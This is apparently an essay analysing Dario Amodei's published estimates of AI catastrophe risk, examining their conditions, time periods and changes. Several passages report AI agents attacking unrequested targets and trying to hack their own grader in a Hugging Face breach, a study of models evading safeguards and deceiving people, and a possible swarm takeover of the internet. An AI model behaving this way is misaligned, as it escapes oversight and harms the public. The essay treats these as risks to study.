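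Amodei doesn't seem to expect safety efforts to stay at their current level, though. In the January essay, he wants governments to start with laws that make AI companies disclose what they know about risks, and to pass stronger ones if strong evidence of danger appears. To estimate the risk at current efforts, he would have had to ignore that plan. People can do this when they want to warn someone, but they usually state the assumption if they want the number to be understood.

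The no-further-effort reading is harder to reconcile with what Amodei has written, especially about biology. He writes that "without countermeasures", AI is likely to keep lowering the barrier to destruction on a larger and larger scale. He worries that many people would like to kill on a massive scale, and that if they had an easy way to do it, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Existing safeguards would soon fall behind if nobody added to them. Anthropic regularly upgrades its classifiers, some companies don't use any, and Amodei says people can trick every model into ignoring its training. He also fears that governments could use AI to seize or entrench power. Given these worries, 25 percent would be a surprisingly low estimate of the chance of catastrophe if everyone stopped working on new defenses.

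Amodei writes that mass murder may not appeal to most disturbed people if it takes months of patient work, and that he would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. But he calls this "very flimsy protection to rely on", so it probably didn't lower his estimate very much.

### Forecasting something you are trying to prevent

Forecasting a catastrophe is awkward for Amodei because the chance of one depends partly on what he decides to do. People don't normally forecast their own decisions. A woman on a diving board decides whether to jump rather than working out the probability that she will. One might conclude that Amodei can't sensibly include his own company's safety work in a forecast, and that his figure must leave it out.

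This difficulty is smaller than it looks. Other people make most of the choices that matter, and Amodei can forecast what Congress, the Chinese government or OpenAI will do as any outsider can. He can even forecast much of what Anthropic will do, just as someone who has run every Monday for ten years can say he'll probably run next Monday, although he is free not to.

A public forecast can also change what people do. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Google chief executive Sundar Pichai argues that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. If Pichai is right, an alarming forecast could turn out false because people acted on it. Suppose, in the invented example, that the chance of adequate effort is only 40 percent if Amodei says nothing, which makes the overall risk about 31 percent, and that each percentage point of risk he announces raises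 the chance of adequate effort by 0.6 points. If he announces 31 percent, the response lowers the risk to about 22 percent, so his forecast is wrong. A forecast of 24 percent would be accurate, because the risk after people respond to it is also 24 percent.

So a forecaster can allow for the audience's reaction, at least when he knows roughly how strong it will be. Amodei can't know that precisely, and he sees that the reaction could go the other way. He has complained that belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling, which suggests he worries that frightened people will give up. Not knowing how people will react makes his estimate less certain, but it doesn't make the estimate conditional.

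### The objection to a single p(doom)

Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't reduce their views to one number. In a note to their list of expert opinions, *If Anyone Builds It* calls the practice "defeatist" and contrasts it with giving several probabilities that each assume a different response from society. Two people may have the same high p(doom), one because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe and the other because they think it can but won't. If most experts believe the world could prevent a catastrophe but the public hears that it can't, people may stop trying, and the misunderstanding could lead to a preventable disaster.

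In the formula, someone who thinks the world *can't* prevent catastrophe has a high P(D|S), while someone who thinks it *won't* has a low P(S). Amodei's essays show that he thinks the world can. Anyone who sees only "25 percent" misses this, and might assume he thinks the outcome is up to chance. That could be one reason he hates the term p(doom), as he told VandeHei, although Axios doesn't report his reasons.

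The best reply is that conditional probabilities alone don't tell anyone what to expect. A hospital director might have to decide how much to spend on preparing for a pandemic that AI could help someone start, with no say over what AI companies or governments do. If Amodei told her only that the risk was 3 percent with adequate effort and 50 percent without it, she would still have to guess how likely adequate effort was, and he is in a much better position to guess than she is. She needs the average of the two risks, weighted by how likely he thinks each level of effort is. A legislator who can increase the effort does need the separate risks.

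Conditional probabilities can also be ambiguous. Amodei would take "if society responds well" to mean a slower race, while Häggström would take it to mean an end to the race, so they could give different numbers for what sounds like the same condition. The objection is a good argument for publishing the conditional estimates alongside the overall one, but a much weaker argument for dropping the overall one. Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask readers to ignore such numbers either. They treat the experts' figures as evidence of an emergency, and they think even a 5 percent chance of AI killing everyone would justify extreme alarm.

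They object to p(doom) because it mixes up how dangerous AI is with how well society will respond, which means they understand it as an unconditional forecast. Not everyone uses the term that way, but their reading is some evidence about what VandeHei was asking for and what Amodei, who knew the term and hated it, thought he was answering.

### The likeliest reading

The 25 percent figure is probably an unconditional forecast, except that Amodei may have taken the arrival of powerful AI for granted. A rough estimate is about 65 percent for that reading, 25 percent for the current-efforts reading, and 10 percent for the no-further-effort reading. The essays are weak evidence for any of the three, because someone giving a conditional estimate could have written nearly all of the same sentences. The estimates depend more on his plain answer to a question with no "if" in it, and on his explanation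 to Chang, in which he seemed to describe the danger that remains despite Anthropic's work.

The July 2023 remark supports the same reading, but less clearly, because "maybe 10% or 20%" was a loose answer to a question about optimism. For the October 2023 range, this reading depends mostly on assuming that he used such numbers consistently, and it could be overturned if the recording shows that he attached even one condition to the range.

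Amodei may well also never have chosen between these readings. He may have had a general sense that things would probably go well but could easily go badly, and picked a number that matched it. An interviewer could find out by asking him whether the 25 percent allows for the safety work he expects people to do, and what the figure would be if they did no more than they're doing now.

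## Deciding what period the figures cover

None of Amodei's figures has a known deadline, though the recording of the October 2023 podcast may contain one. An interviewer could settle the period by asking him "By when?", but nobody seems to have done so.

Amodei could have meant the next few years, the whole transition to powerful AI however long it takes, or any time in the future. His remarks about timing fit the transition best, though not conclusively.

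### What he expected in 2023

When Jeremy Kahn asked him about existential risk in July 2023, Amodei sorted the dangers by when he expected them. People already faced the short-term dangers, such as bias and misinformation. The medium-term dangers would come "in a couple years", as models got good enough at science, engineering and biology to help people do very bad things. The long-term dangers would come from models that act on their own, on the internet or through a robot, and might be hard to stop. He put existential risk at the extreme end of the long-term dangers and gave it no date.

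Amodei also advised the audience not to "freak out" about existential risks. According to Oreskovic, he said they were "not going to happen tomorrow" but were "at the end of that exponential", meaning the accelerating rise in what AI can do. He was tying the danger to a level of capability, which AI might reach early or late.

The period depends partly on what Amodei meant by "go wrong", which he didn't specify. If he meant an existential catastrophe, he can hardly have meant a 10 or 20 percent chance of it by 2025. If he also meant to include a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, some of the risk could have come that soon.

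Amodei gave more detail a few weeks later in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, where the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked when he expected AI at roughly human level. Amodei thought that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, unless companies or governments slowed things down for safety. But he suspected that such a model would not yet be existentially dangerous. AI that could take over most AI research might also come later, and he found the timing after that point "a little murky".

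This makes a deadline of two or three years unlikely for the 2023 figures, but it doesn't rule out one of five or six. Earlier in the same conversation, Amodei listed several thresholds, including an alignment disaster and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and said he suspected "they will all come within a few years".

Patel also asked about Amodei's testimony to the US Senate the week before, when he had warned that models could enable large-scale bioterrorism in two to three years. Anthropic had spent about six months working through every step of an attack with biosecurity experts. Some steps depend on knowledge that isn't in textbooks, such as how to tell that a lab procedure failed because the temperature was too low. Models usually couldn't supply this knowledge, but sometimes they could, and they were improving. Amodei said he wasn't certain that models would enable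 such attacks in two or three years: "It could be 50-50."

In that answer he gave a probability and a period together, which he has never done for catastrophe in any published quotation. But he was forecasting what models would be *able* to help with. The probability that somebody would then carry out an attack is separate and presumably lower.

### How close he thinks the danger is now

In the summer of 2025, Alex Kantrowitz, the host of Big Technology Podcast, told Amodei that his timelines were about the shortest of any major lab leader's. "It really depends what you mean by timeline," Amodei answered, according to the transcript on The Singju Post. He said he was "totally fine" with the possibility that his warnings would end up looking silly. Less than two months later, he gave Jim VandeHei the 25 percent figure.

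In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that there was a decent chance of powerful AI in one to two years and "a very strong chance it comes in the next few". He thought AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if progress continued at its long-running pace. He also asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, with 50 million people more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He offered that date as part of a thought experiment, and elsewhere in the essay he acknowledged that powerful AI could be considerably further off.

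He has largely kept to these dates. In a 2026 discussion with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the moderator asked Amodei whether he stood by his forecast of 2026 or 2027. Amodei replied that it was hard to know exactly, but he didn't think the forecast would be "that far off", according to a transcript on Versolexis. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that another year or two of the same trends would probably be enough. He thought biological risks might soon follow the cybersecurity risks that had already arrived, and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". He also wrote that the most powerful systems might come to threaten humanity itself, "perhaps relatively soon".

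Amodei's most urgent warning came in September 2026, after hundreds of AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to break into the system that graded their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the damage could grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

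The warning covers roughly March to September 2027, but Amodei gave no probability for it, so its dates can't be used as the missing period for the 25 percent estimate. He was also describing what a swarm could do, and he measured the initial damage in money. Losing control of the whole internet would be very bad, but it might not count as things going "really, really badly" in the sense he meant on stage with VandeHei.

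### Why the transition fits best

Amodei usually describes AI risk as something humanity has to get through. He opens his January essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. He calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" and writes that his earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, described a civilization that had reached adulthood and dealt with the risks. In November 2026, he called the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". In an interview that Bloomberg Originals released in June, he told Emily Chang that life would be much better "if we can get through this".

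These could be figures of speech, but Amodei also gives a reason to expect the danger to peak during the transition from AI that is less powerful than humans to AI that is more powerful. Training might leave a model with hidden flaws, and he thinks they are particularly likely to appear then. A model that has passed that point can do many more things, including hiding what it does. Someone who believes this will naturally associate the risk with the transition, whether it happens in 2027 or 2040.

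Most of this evidence is from 2026, after he gave his estimates. But he had already placed existential risk at the end of the exponential in 2023, so the later essays seem to develop an earlier view.

A fixed period of a few years fits less well, especially for the October 2023 range. If Amodei had meant three years, only about five months would have been left when Chang quoted the range back to him on April 30, 2026 (the date given in a photo caption in Ma 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). Amodei treated the range as a description of the present. He can't have thought civilization had a 10 to 25 percent chance of collapsing by October, or he would have been much more agitated. But he may not have thought about the dates at all, so this is only modest evidence against a short deadline.

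Amodei's September 2025 figure could cover the next few years or the transition to powerful AI. These periods are hard to tell apart because he expected the transition to begin within a few years, but the difference matters if powerful AI is late. If progress stalled until 2035, the risk by 2030 would be much lower, but the delay alone would give him no reason to lower a figure for the transition, since the danger would only be postponed.

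The third possibility is that he meant a catastrophe at any time in the future. "Things go really, really badly" sounds like a description of the final outcome. His comparison of Anthropic to an airline also suggests this reading, since an airline that flies forever will probably have a crash eventually. But if he thinks most of the danger falls in the transition, his estimate for all time should be only slightly higher than his estimate for the transition. The choice of period matters more for someone who expects new dangers in every century.

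I roughly estimate a 60 percent chance that the figures cover the transition, a 25 percent chance that they have no time limit, and a 15 percent chance that they cover a fixed period of a few years. As with the condition, Amodei may have had no definite period in mind.

If the figures cover the whole transition, nobody can tell whether the forecast was right until the transition is over, and Amodei hasn't said how anyone would know that it was. His picture of adulthood, with the risks dealt with, is too vague to date. He might reasonably say that the transition ends when defenses against engineered viruses work and companies can reliably check a model's goals, but people would still argue about whether that had happened.

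### When AI arrives and when catastrophe follows

If a town council knows exactly when a new motorway will open, it knows the earliest time a fatal crash could happen there. It can't work out from the opening date when the first one will happen, or whether there will be one in the road's first ten years.

Amodei often talks about when powerful AI will arrive, but a catastrophe could come years later. If he expects powerful AI in 2027 and puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent, he isn't necessarily forecasting a 25 percent chance of catastrophe in 2027. The first dangerous model might behave well for years, and a flaw in its training might appear only when someone gives it control of something important. A terrorist group might take a long time to learn how to use it, and a government that used AI to seize power might do so gradually. Amodei also told Patel he thought AI could seem human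 in conversation before it became existentially dangerous, which leaves another gap before the first dangerous model.

Uncertainty about the arrival date also matters. Suppose powerful AI is equally likely to arrive at the start of 2028 or the start of 2036, and that either way there's a 25 percent chance of catastrophe in the following five years and none at any other time. The chance of catastrophe during the transition is then 25 percent, but the chance by the end of 2032 is only 12.5 percent, because there's a 50 percent chance that the danger won't have started by then.

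Suppose forecasters learn that AI will not arrive until 2036. The chance of catastrophe by the end of 2032 drops to zero, while the chance during the transition stays at 25 percent. In practice, researchers might use the extra time for safety work that lowers the 25 percent figure too, but a wasted delay wouldn't lower it.

### Converting the figure to an annual risk

Converting a total probability into an annual risk shows how much the missing period matters. Let r be the annual risk, and suppose for the moment that it's the same every year. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. If the total risk is 25 percent, the chance of getting through all n years is 75 percent:

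(1 − r)^n = 0.75

Solving for r gives:

r = 1 − 0.75^(1/n)

For the bottom of Amodei's 2023 range, replace 0.75 with 0.90. The results for several periods are:

| Period | Annual risk if the total is 10% | Annual risk if the total is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 30 years | 0.35% | 0.95% |
| 100 years | 0.11% | 0.29% |

A 25 percent risk of catastrophe works out to an annual risk of nearly 6 percent if it covers five years, but less than a third of 1 percent if it covers a hundred. The first is about 19 times the second, while going from the bottom of Amodei's range, 10 percent, to the top, 25 percent, changes the annual risk by less than a factor of three. The period therefore matters more than the choice of percentage to anyone using the figure to decide how urgently to act.

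Dividing 25 percent by the number of years slightly understates the annual risk. Over five years, for example, it gives 5 percent a year instead of 5.6. The annual risk applies only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened, so each year's risk is a percentage of a slightly smaller set of futures.

A difference in period can also explain the whole gap between two estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is a steady 1.05 percent or so a year should say 10 percent when asked about the next ten years and 25 percent when asked about the next 27.

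### Why a constant risk is a poor model

The formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which Amodei clearly doesn't believe. Looking back at 2023, he writes that models weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, and that slowing down then to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In January 2026, he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

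In the invented example below, the danger rises as powerful AI arrives and then falls, and the total risk over eight years is 25 percent. The last column shows the running total at the end of each year if the risk were a constant 3.5 percent a year, which also reaches 25 percent by the end.

| Year | Annual risk in a transition | Total so far in a transition | Total so far at a constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
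| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 3% | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 7% | 10.7% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 8% | 17.8% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 5% | 21.9% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 2% | 23.5% | 19.4% |
| 7 | 1% | 24.3% | 22.3% |
| 8 | 1% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The constant model makes the first year look more than three times as dangerous as it is, and the fourth year less than half as dangerous. This could easily mislead a legislator. If a new safety law took two years to pass, in the transition it would come into force just before the worst of the danger, with most of the risk still ahead. If it took five years, nearly all of the danger would have passed. With a constant risk, the extra three years would still matter, but much less.

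The two models differ even more after year eight. If humanity reaches that point safely, the constant model implies another 25 percent risk over the next eight years, and another over the eight after that. Under the transition model, little risk from AI would remain, so 25 percent would be far too high an estimate by then.

The truth could lie between the two models. Amodei worries that somebody will use AI for mass murder, and that danger would outlast the transition unless vaccines and other defenses kept up. The annual risk in his estimate might therefore peak and then fall to a low level above zero. An average over the whole period would still be a poor guide to the risk in any single year.

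### Mistakes about the period

Readers often infer a deadline from the text around a number. Scribner opens his explainer with AI researchers' warnings that AI might kill off humanity "in the next decade", and further down lists Amodei's 10 to 25 percent without a period. A reader could easily assume that the decade applies to Amodei's figure too. Some of his colleagues use that period, including Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, but Amodei hasn't adopted it.

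Reading Amodei's 25 percent risk as a figure for the next decade may not be far off. If he thought there was an 80 percent chance that the whole transition would take place within ten years, a 25 percent risk for the transition would mean at least 20 percent for the decade. But it would be a mistake to present that as his forecast, because it depends on a guess about how soon he expects the danger to pass. Someone who expects powerful AI much later would get a far lower figure for the decade from the same 25 percent.

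Treating the 25 percent as an annual rate is a much worse mistake. It would mean a 44 percent chance of catastrophe within two years, 76 percent within five and 94 percent within ten. Amodei can't have meant that, because he told VandeHei there was a 75 percent chance that things go really, really well. Chang's remark about an airplane with a 25 percent chance of crashing, which The AI Corner reproduces, might encourage the mistake because people usually fly more than once. Her comparison works only if humanity takes a single flight. It then fits the transition reading fairly well, since passengers care about whether they will land safely, not how much of the risk falls in each hour.

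The October 2023 episode of The Logan Bartlett Show has "AI Predictions Through 2030" in its title, which suggests another false deadline. If Amodei's range ran to the end of 2030, it would imply an average risk of about 1.4 to 3.9 percent a year, starting when models were, in his view, too weak to be very dangerous. Critics could also unfairly call him too gloomy if 2031 began without a catastrophe, although he may never have had that deadline in mind.

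Amodei's September 2026 warning was about what AI would be able to do, but it could be misread as a forecast of doom within months. Ma reported it in Fortune beside a similar warning from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, under a headline about something terrifying that "could happen in a matter of months". Coxon had also been talking about AI's capabilities, which he expected to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. Combining the 25 percent with this headline gives a one-in-four chance of catastrophe by September 2027, which neither man predicted.

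Amodei's "6 to 12 months" could instead have come from his discussion with Hassabis, where, according to Versolexis, he said that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing most of the work of his software engineers. A writer who found the phrase out of context could easily mistake this forecast about programming for part of a warning about the internet.

Even when a report gives the correct length for a forecast's period, it should also give the starting date. If Amodei had said in October 2023 that the risk was 25 percent over ten years, the period would end in October 2033, however often newspapers repeated the number. If the annual risk were constant and no catastrophe had occurred by October 2026, the risk over the remaining seven years would be about 18 percent. A journalist who wrote "25 percent in the next ten years" at that point would be extending the period by three years and attributing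 to Amodei a forecast he had never made.

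## Testing whether 25 percent is a change of view

Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25 percent in October 2023 and a single figure of 25 percent in September 2025. He may have become more worried, or he may have been restating the same view.

Amodei may have held the same view in 2025 as in 2023 and given one number instead of a range. If so, the 2025 number should fall inside the 2023 range, he should have no explanation of what changed his mind, and he should still accept the old range when someone quotes it to him.

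His estimate may instead have actually risen. If so, we would expect him to have learned something between the two interviews that he hadn't expected in 2023. Ideally he would have said so, and any later figures should be 25 percent or higher.

Amodei may instead have answered a different question in 2025. If so, the wording of the two exchanges should differ in a way that makes the 2025 figure higher, and he would repeat his 2023 answer if asked the 2023 question again.

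More than one of these could be true. He might have become slightly more worried and also rounded up.

### How big the increase would be

The size of the increase depends on which part of the 2023 range Amodei started from. The increase is easiest to measure in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 25 percent probability equals odds of 0.25 to 0.75, or 1 to 3.

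| Estimate in 2023 | Odds in 2023 | Increase in odds needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (bottom of the range) | 1 to 9 | 3 times |
| 17.5% (midpoint) | 1 to 4.7 | 1.6 times |
| 25% (top of the range) | 1 to 3 | None |

Odds are useful here because new evidence should multiply them by the probability of seeing that evidence if catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if catastrophe isn't coming. Suppose a forecaster thinks there was an 80 percent chance of seeing AI models deceive their testers by 2025 if the world is heading for catastrophe, and a 51 percent chance if it isn't. Seeing the deception should then multiply the forecaster's odds of catastrophe by about 1.6, raising their probability from 17.5 percent to 25 percent.

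Two years of AI news could easily supply evidence that weak. But an increase this small could also come from rounding. Few people on a stage would say "17.5 percent". Someone with a range of 10 to 25 percent who had to pick one round number would probably say 10, 15, 20 or 25, while someone whose estimate had gone up might say 25, 30, 40 or 50. So an answer of 25 percent hardly helps to decide between the two explanations. An answer of 40 percent would have helped much more.

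Amodei's answers also varied when there was little reason to think his views had changed. In July 2023 he told Jeremy Kahn "maybe 10% or 20%", and less than three months later he gave a range that went up to 25%. If the top of his estimate can move five points in that time, a difference of seven and a half points over two years isn't strong evidence that his view changed.

### Differences in the question and the wording

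Press reports from October 2023 quote or paraphrase part of what Amodei said on the podcast. IBTimes UK quotes him on the possibility of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation". *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe*, published by the cryptocurrency data site CryptoRank, similarly describes a catastrophic event with far-reaching consequences for human civilization. In 2025 he spoke of things going "really, really badly" without specifying a scale.

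If "really, really badly" is the broader of the two, the same beliefs would lead to a higher estimate. A dictator using AI to keep one large country under permanent surveillance would be a very bad outcome, but it might not be a civilization-scale catastrophe. Someone who put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 17.5 percent, and the chance of only a lesser disaster of this kind at another 7.5 percent, could have given both of Amodei's answers without changing his mind.

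The rest of the 2025 interview makes it a little more plausible that "things" covers much more than extinction. According to Axios (2025), Amodei told VandeHei that letting American companies sell chips to China could be the "most disastrous national security decision" of the presidential term, and that AI's ability to displace workers was accelerating.

But VandeHei had asked for Amodei's p(doom), which Axios explained as the chance that AI destroys humanity. If Amodei had that definition in mind, his 2025 estimate covered a narrower set of outcomes than his 2023 estimate, and 25 percent would be a bigger increase than it appears. That reading is less likely, because his own phrase doesn't sound like a synonym for extinction.

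His two figures in 2025 left no room for a middling outcome, which could also have raised the 25 percent figure. Suppose he believed there was a 17.5 percent chance of a very bad outcome, a 52.5 percent chance of a very good one and a 30 percent chance of something in between. If he ignored the middle and scaled up the other two to total 100 percent, he would get exactly 25 and 75. He surely didn't do this calculation on stage, but people who sort everything into good and bad do something like it without noticing.

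Early press coverage added to the confusion. In 2023, IBTimes UK wrote that Amodei saw up to a one-in-four chance of AI "destroying the world". A reader who saw only that article would find no increase in 2025. This may be why Axios wrote that he was already on record at 25 percent.

### What two years without a catastrophe should do

Nearly two years passed between the podcast and the Axios interview without an AI catastrophe. If Amodei's view of the danger hadn't changed, should his estimate have gone down?

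That depends on the time horizon. Suppose he meant in October 2023 that there was a 17.5 percent chance of catastrophe by October 2033, with the same annual risk throughout. The chance of getting through all ten years was 82.5 percent. After two safe years only eight remain, so the chance of catastrophe by the same date is:

1 − 0.825^(8/10) ≈ 0.143

An unchanged view would therefore have produced about 14.3 percent in 2025. Going from there to 25 percent doubles the odds, so on these assumptions the increase is larger than it looks. The effect is stronger for short periods and almost disappears for long ones:

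| Period of the 2023 forecast | Estimate in 2023 | Same view two years later, at constant annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 17.5% | 10.9% |
| 10 years | 17.5% | 14.3% |
| 30 years | 17.5% | 16.4% |
| 100 years | 17.5% | 17.2% |

If all the risk lies ahead, the figure stays at 17.5 percent, because the time already passed without a catastrophe is no evidence about the risk to come. Amodei's view of the danger was much closer to this case. Fortune (2024) reports that in November 2024, halfway between the two estimates, he said models "are not smart enough" and "not autonomous enough" to pose much serious risk to people. He would hardly have been reassured when such models didn't cause a catastrophe.

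A forecast that always covers the next ten years can rise as time passes even if the forecaster's view of AI stays the same. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, spread evenly over the years 2028 to 2037, and expects no danger at any other time. At the start of 2024, the next ten years included six of the dangerous ones, so this person should have said 15 percent. At the start of 2026, they included eight, so the answer should have been 20 percent.

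Amodei probably meant the whole transition to powerful AI, so the passage of time should have made little difference to his estimate. It therefore doesn't explain a rise in the estimate or hide one.

### A higher forecast with no more dangerous technology

If the 25 percent is an unconditional forecast, it depends partly on how well Amodei expects people to respond. In the invented example from earlier, the risk was 3 percent with adequate safety efforts and 50 percent without them. If the chance of adequate effort was 70 percent in 2023, the overall risk was:

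0.03 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 0.17

If this forecaster then lowered the chance of adequate effort to 53 percent, the overall risk would rise to 25 percent. The increase would come only from lower confidence in governments and companies, since the technology would be as dangerous as before.

Amodei had reasons to become less confident. Anthropic backed a California bill to regulate AI, as Fortune notes, but the bill was vetoed in 2024. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei says that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that by 2025 and 2026 "the pendulum has swung" and AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions. He was also unhappy with the government's choices on the day he said 25 percent, when he complained to VandeHei about chip sales. But he didn't connect any of this to his estimate, and he could have been pessimistic about politicians in 2023 too.

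He may also have become more certain that powerful AI would arrive. Someone who in 2023 saw a 70 percent chance of powerful AI, and a 25 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrived, should have put the overall risk at 17.5 percent. If they were practically certain by 2025 that powerful AI was coming, their overall estimate would rise to 25 percent, again with no change in how dangerous they thought it was.

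Amodei told Alex Kantrowitz in July 2025 that he had "started to become more confident" about the underlying technology, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025). But he still thought progress could stall, so he wasn't practically certain. He also didn't say how confident he had been before.

### Looking for reasons in his interviews

Amodei gave many interviews between the two estimates. In the most relevant ones, he discusses many reasons for concern but much less that seems to have surprised him.

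A forecaster shouldn't raise an estimate when something happens that the estimate already assumed. In July 2023 Amodei already expected models that could act on their own, so when he said in November 2024 that such agents were on the way, he was describing progress he had predicted.

He also explained his worries by citing things he had known for years. In a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, he recalled that while he and his colleagues were still at OpenAI, they believed AI models would become very important and were hard to control because "we grow them more than we build them". They also worried about how people would use the models. He had these concerns before 2021, so they can't explain why his estimate would rise after 2023.

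The July 2025 interview is the best evidence of a change, but it may show only a change in how he talked. He said that as Anthropic got closer to more powerful systems, he had "wanted to say those things more forcefully, more publicly". Models, he said, had gone from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college or PhD student, and the problems he had long predicted were becoming "quite near". He also said scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, had risen from about 3 percent to between 72 and 80 percent in 18 months.

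Someone whose honest range is 10 to 25 percent might well say 25 if he wants to warn people more forcefully, even if his view hasn't changed. Most of what Amodei told Kantrowitz was about how soon the problems would arrive, and a person can think a danger is closer without thinking it is more likely to end badly.

Some news could also have raised his estimate. Axios notes in its article on his answer that Anthropic published a study in June 2025 in which chatbots were increasingly willing to evade safeguards, deceive people and try to steal corporate secrets. The test scenarios were fictional, but the results were evidence about the kind of failure he feared. If models were behaving worse than he had expected, he should have become more worried, but Axios doesn't quote him saying so.

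In the same month, Axios gave his estimate as 10 to 25 percent in an article prompted by a recent interview with him. Axios wrote that he was "on the record" with that range, so the reporters may have taken it from older coverage without asking him again. The article therefore doesn't show that he still held the range three months before he spoke to VandeHei.

Amodei was also open about how little he could know. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) reports that when VandeHei asked about his jobs forecast, he answered, "When an exponential is moving very quickly, you can't be sure." That makes it hard to imagine him carefully revising his estimate of catastrophe from 17.5 percent to 25.

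The most likely explanation is that he held roughly the same view and stated it as one number. A rough estimate is 55 percent for that, 25 percent for a real increase of more than a few points, and 20 percent for a gap that comes mostly from the different question. The main evidence for an unchanged view, none of it strong, is that his number was inside the old range, that he announced no change, and that he let Emily Chang attribute the old range to him in 2026. If he calls 10 percent his best guess and 25 percent an extreme case in the recording of the 2023 podcast, a real increase would become much more likely.

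### What changed his mind in September 2026

Amodei did announce a change of view a year after the Axios interview. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, he wrote that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that, besides investing in preventing risks, AI companies needed to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

He gives two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. He says this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI if left unchecked.

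His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. It did little economic damage and hurt nobody, and he acknowledges that this makes it easy to dismiss. He thinks dismissing it would be a mistake, because a more capable swarm with the same faults could do more harm. He also denies that it was only one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

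Amodei proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access to their work, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He doesn't want companies to stop training models. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

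He gave a similar message on television. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) quotes him calling that growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down". According to the title of the accompanying video, he didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress. Elsewhere, CBS reports that he told correspondent Jo Ling Kent that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

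If the video's title is accurate, it describes a kind of surprise that doesn't appear in his earlier interviews. In July 2025 he called himself "one of the most bullish" people about how fast AI would improve. If the pace surprised even him, he had a good reason to revise his forecasts, at least of when the danger would come.

When Amodei changed his mind in 2026, he said so in a long essay, gave two causes and roughly dated one of them. He did nothing like that when he told VandeHei 25 percent in September 2025, which is also some evidence that the figure wasn't a change of view. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an essay gives him more room than an answer on stage, but he could have said briefly that his estimate had gone up.

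### Why a new policy is not a new probability

In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, an introduction to a French translation of the essay, Puel (2026) describes it as a reversal. Puel writes that in January 2026 Amodei already considered AI an existential risk but thought slowing it down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. By September he was arguing for a voluntary slowdown.

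Amodei's probability of catastrophe may have gone up, but the essay doesn't show that it has, because whether to slow down depends on other things as well as the size of the risk. These include how much a delay would reduce the risk, what would be lost by delaying, and whether other people would go along with the delay.

Amodei says he didn't want a pause in 2023 mostly because a delay would have achieved little. The question for him was "what would you do with the extra time?" He thought the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year has become far more valuable.

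Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent in both 2023 and 2026. In 2023, she thinks a year's delay would lower it to 24 percent, because nobody could do much useful research then. In 2026, she thinks a year's delay would lower it to 15 percent. Delay would also postpone cures, which Amodei takes seriously. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. The forecaster could reasonably decide that a one-point reduction in risk wasn't worth a year of lost cures but that a ten-point reduction was, so she would oppose a delay in 2023 and support one in 2026 even though her estimate was still 25 percent.

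Amodei's own record is another example of this. The podcast on which he gave his range of 10 to 25 percent also had a chapter called "Should we pause AI progress?", according to The Logan Bartlett Show. If he already thought then that a pause made little sense, he opposed one while putting the chance of catastrophe as high as 25 percent. A reader who inferred his probability from his policy views in 2023 would have guessed far too low.

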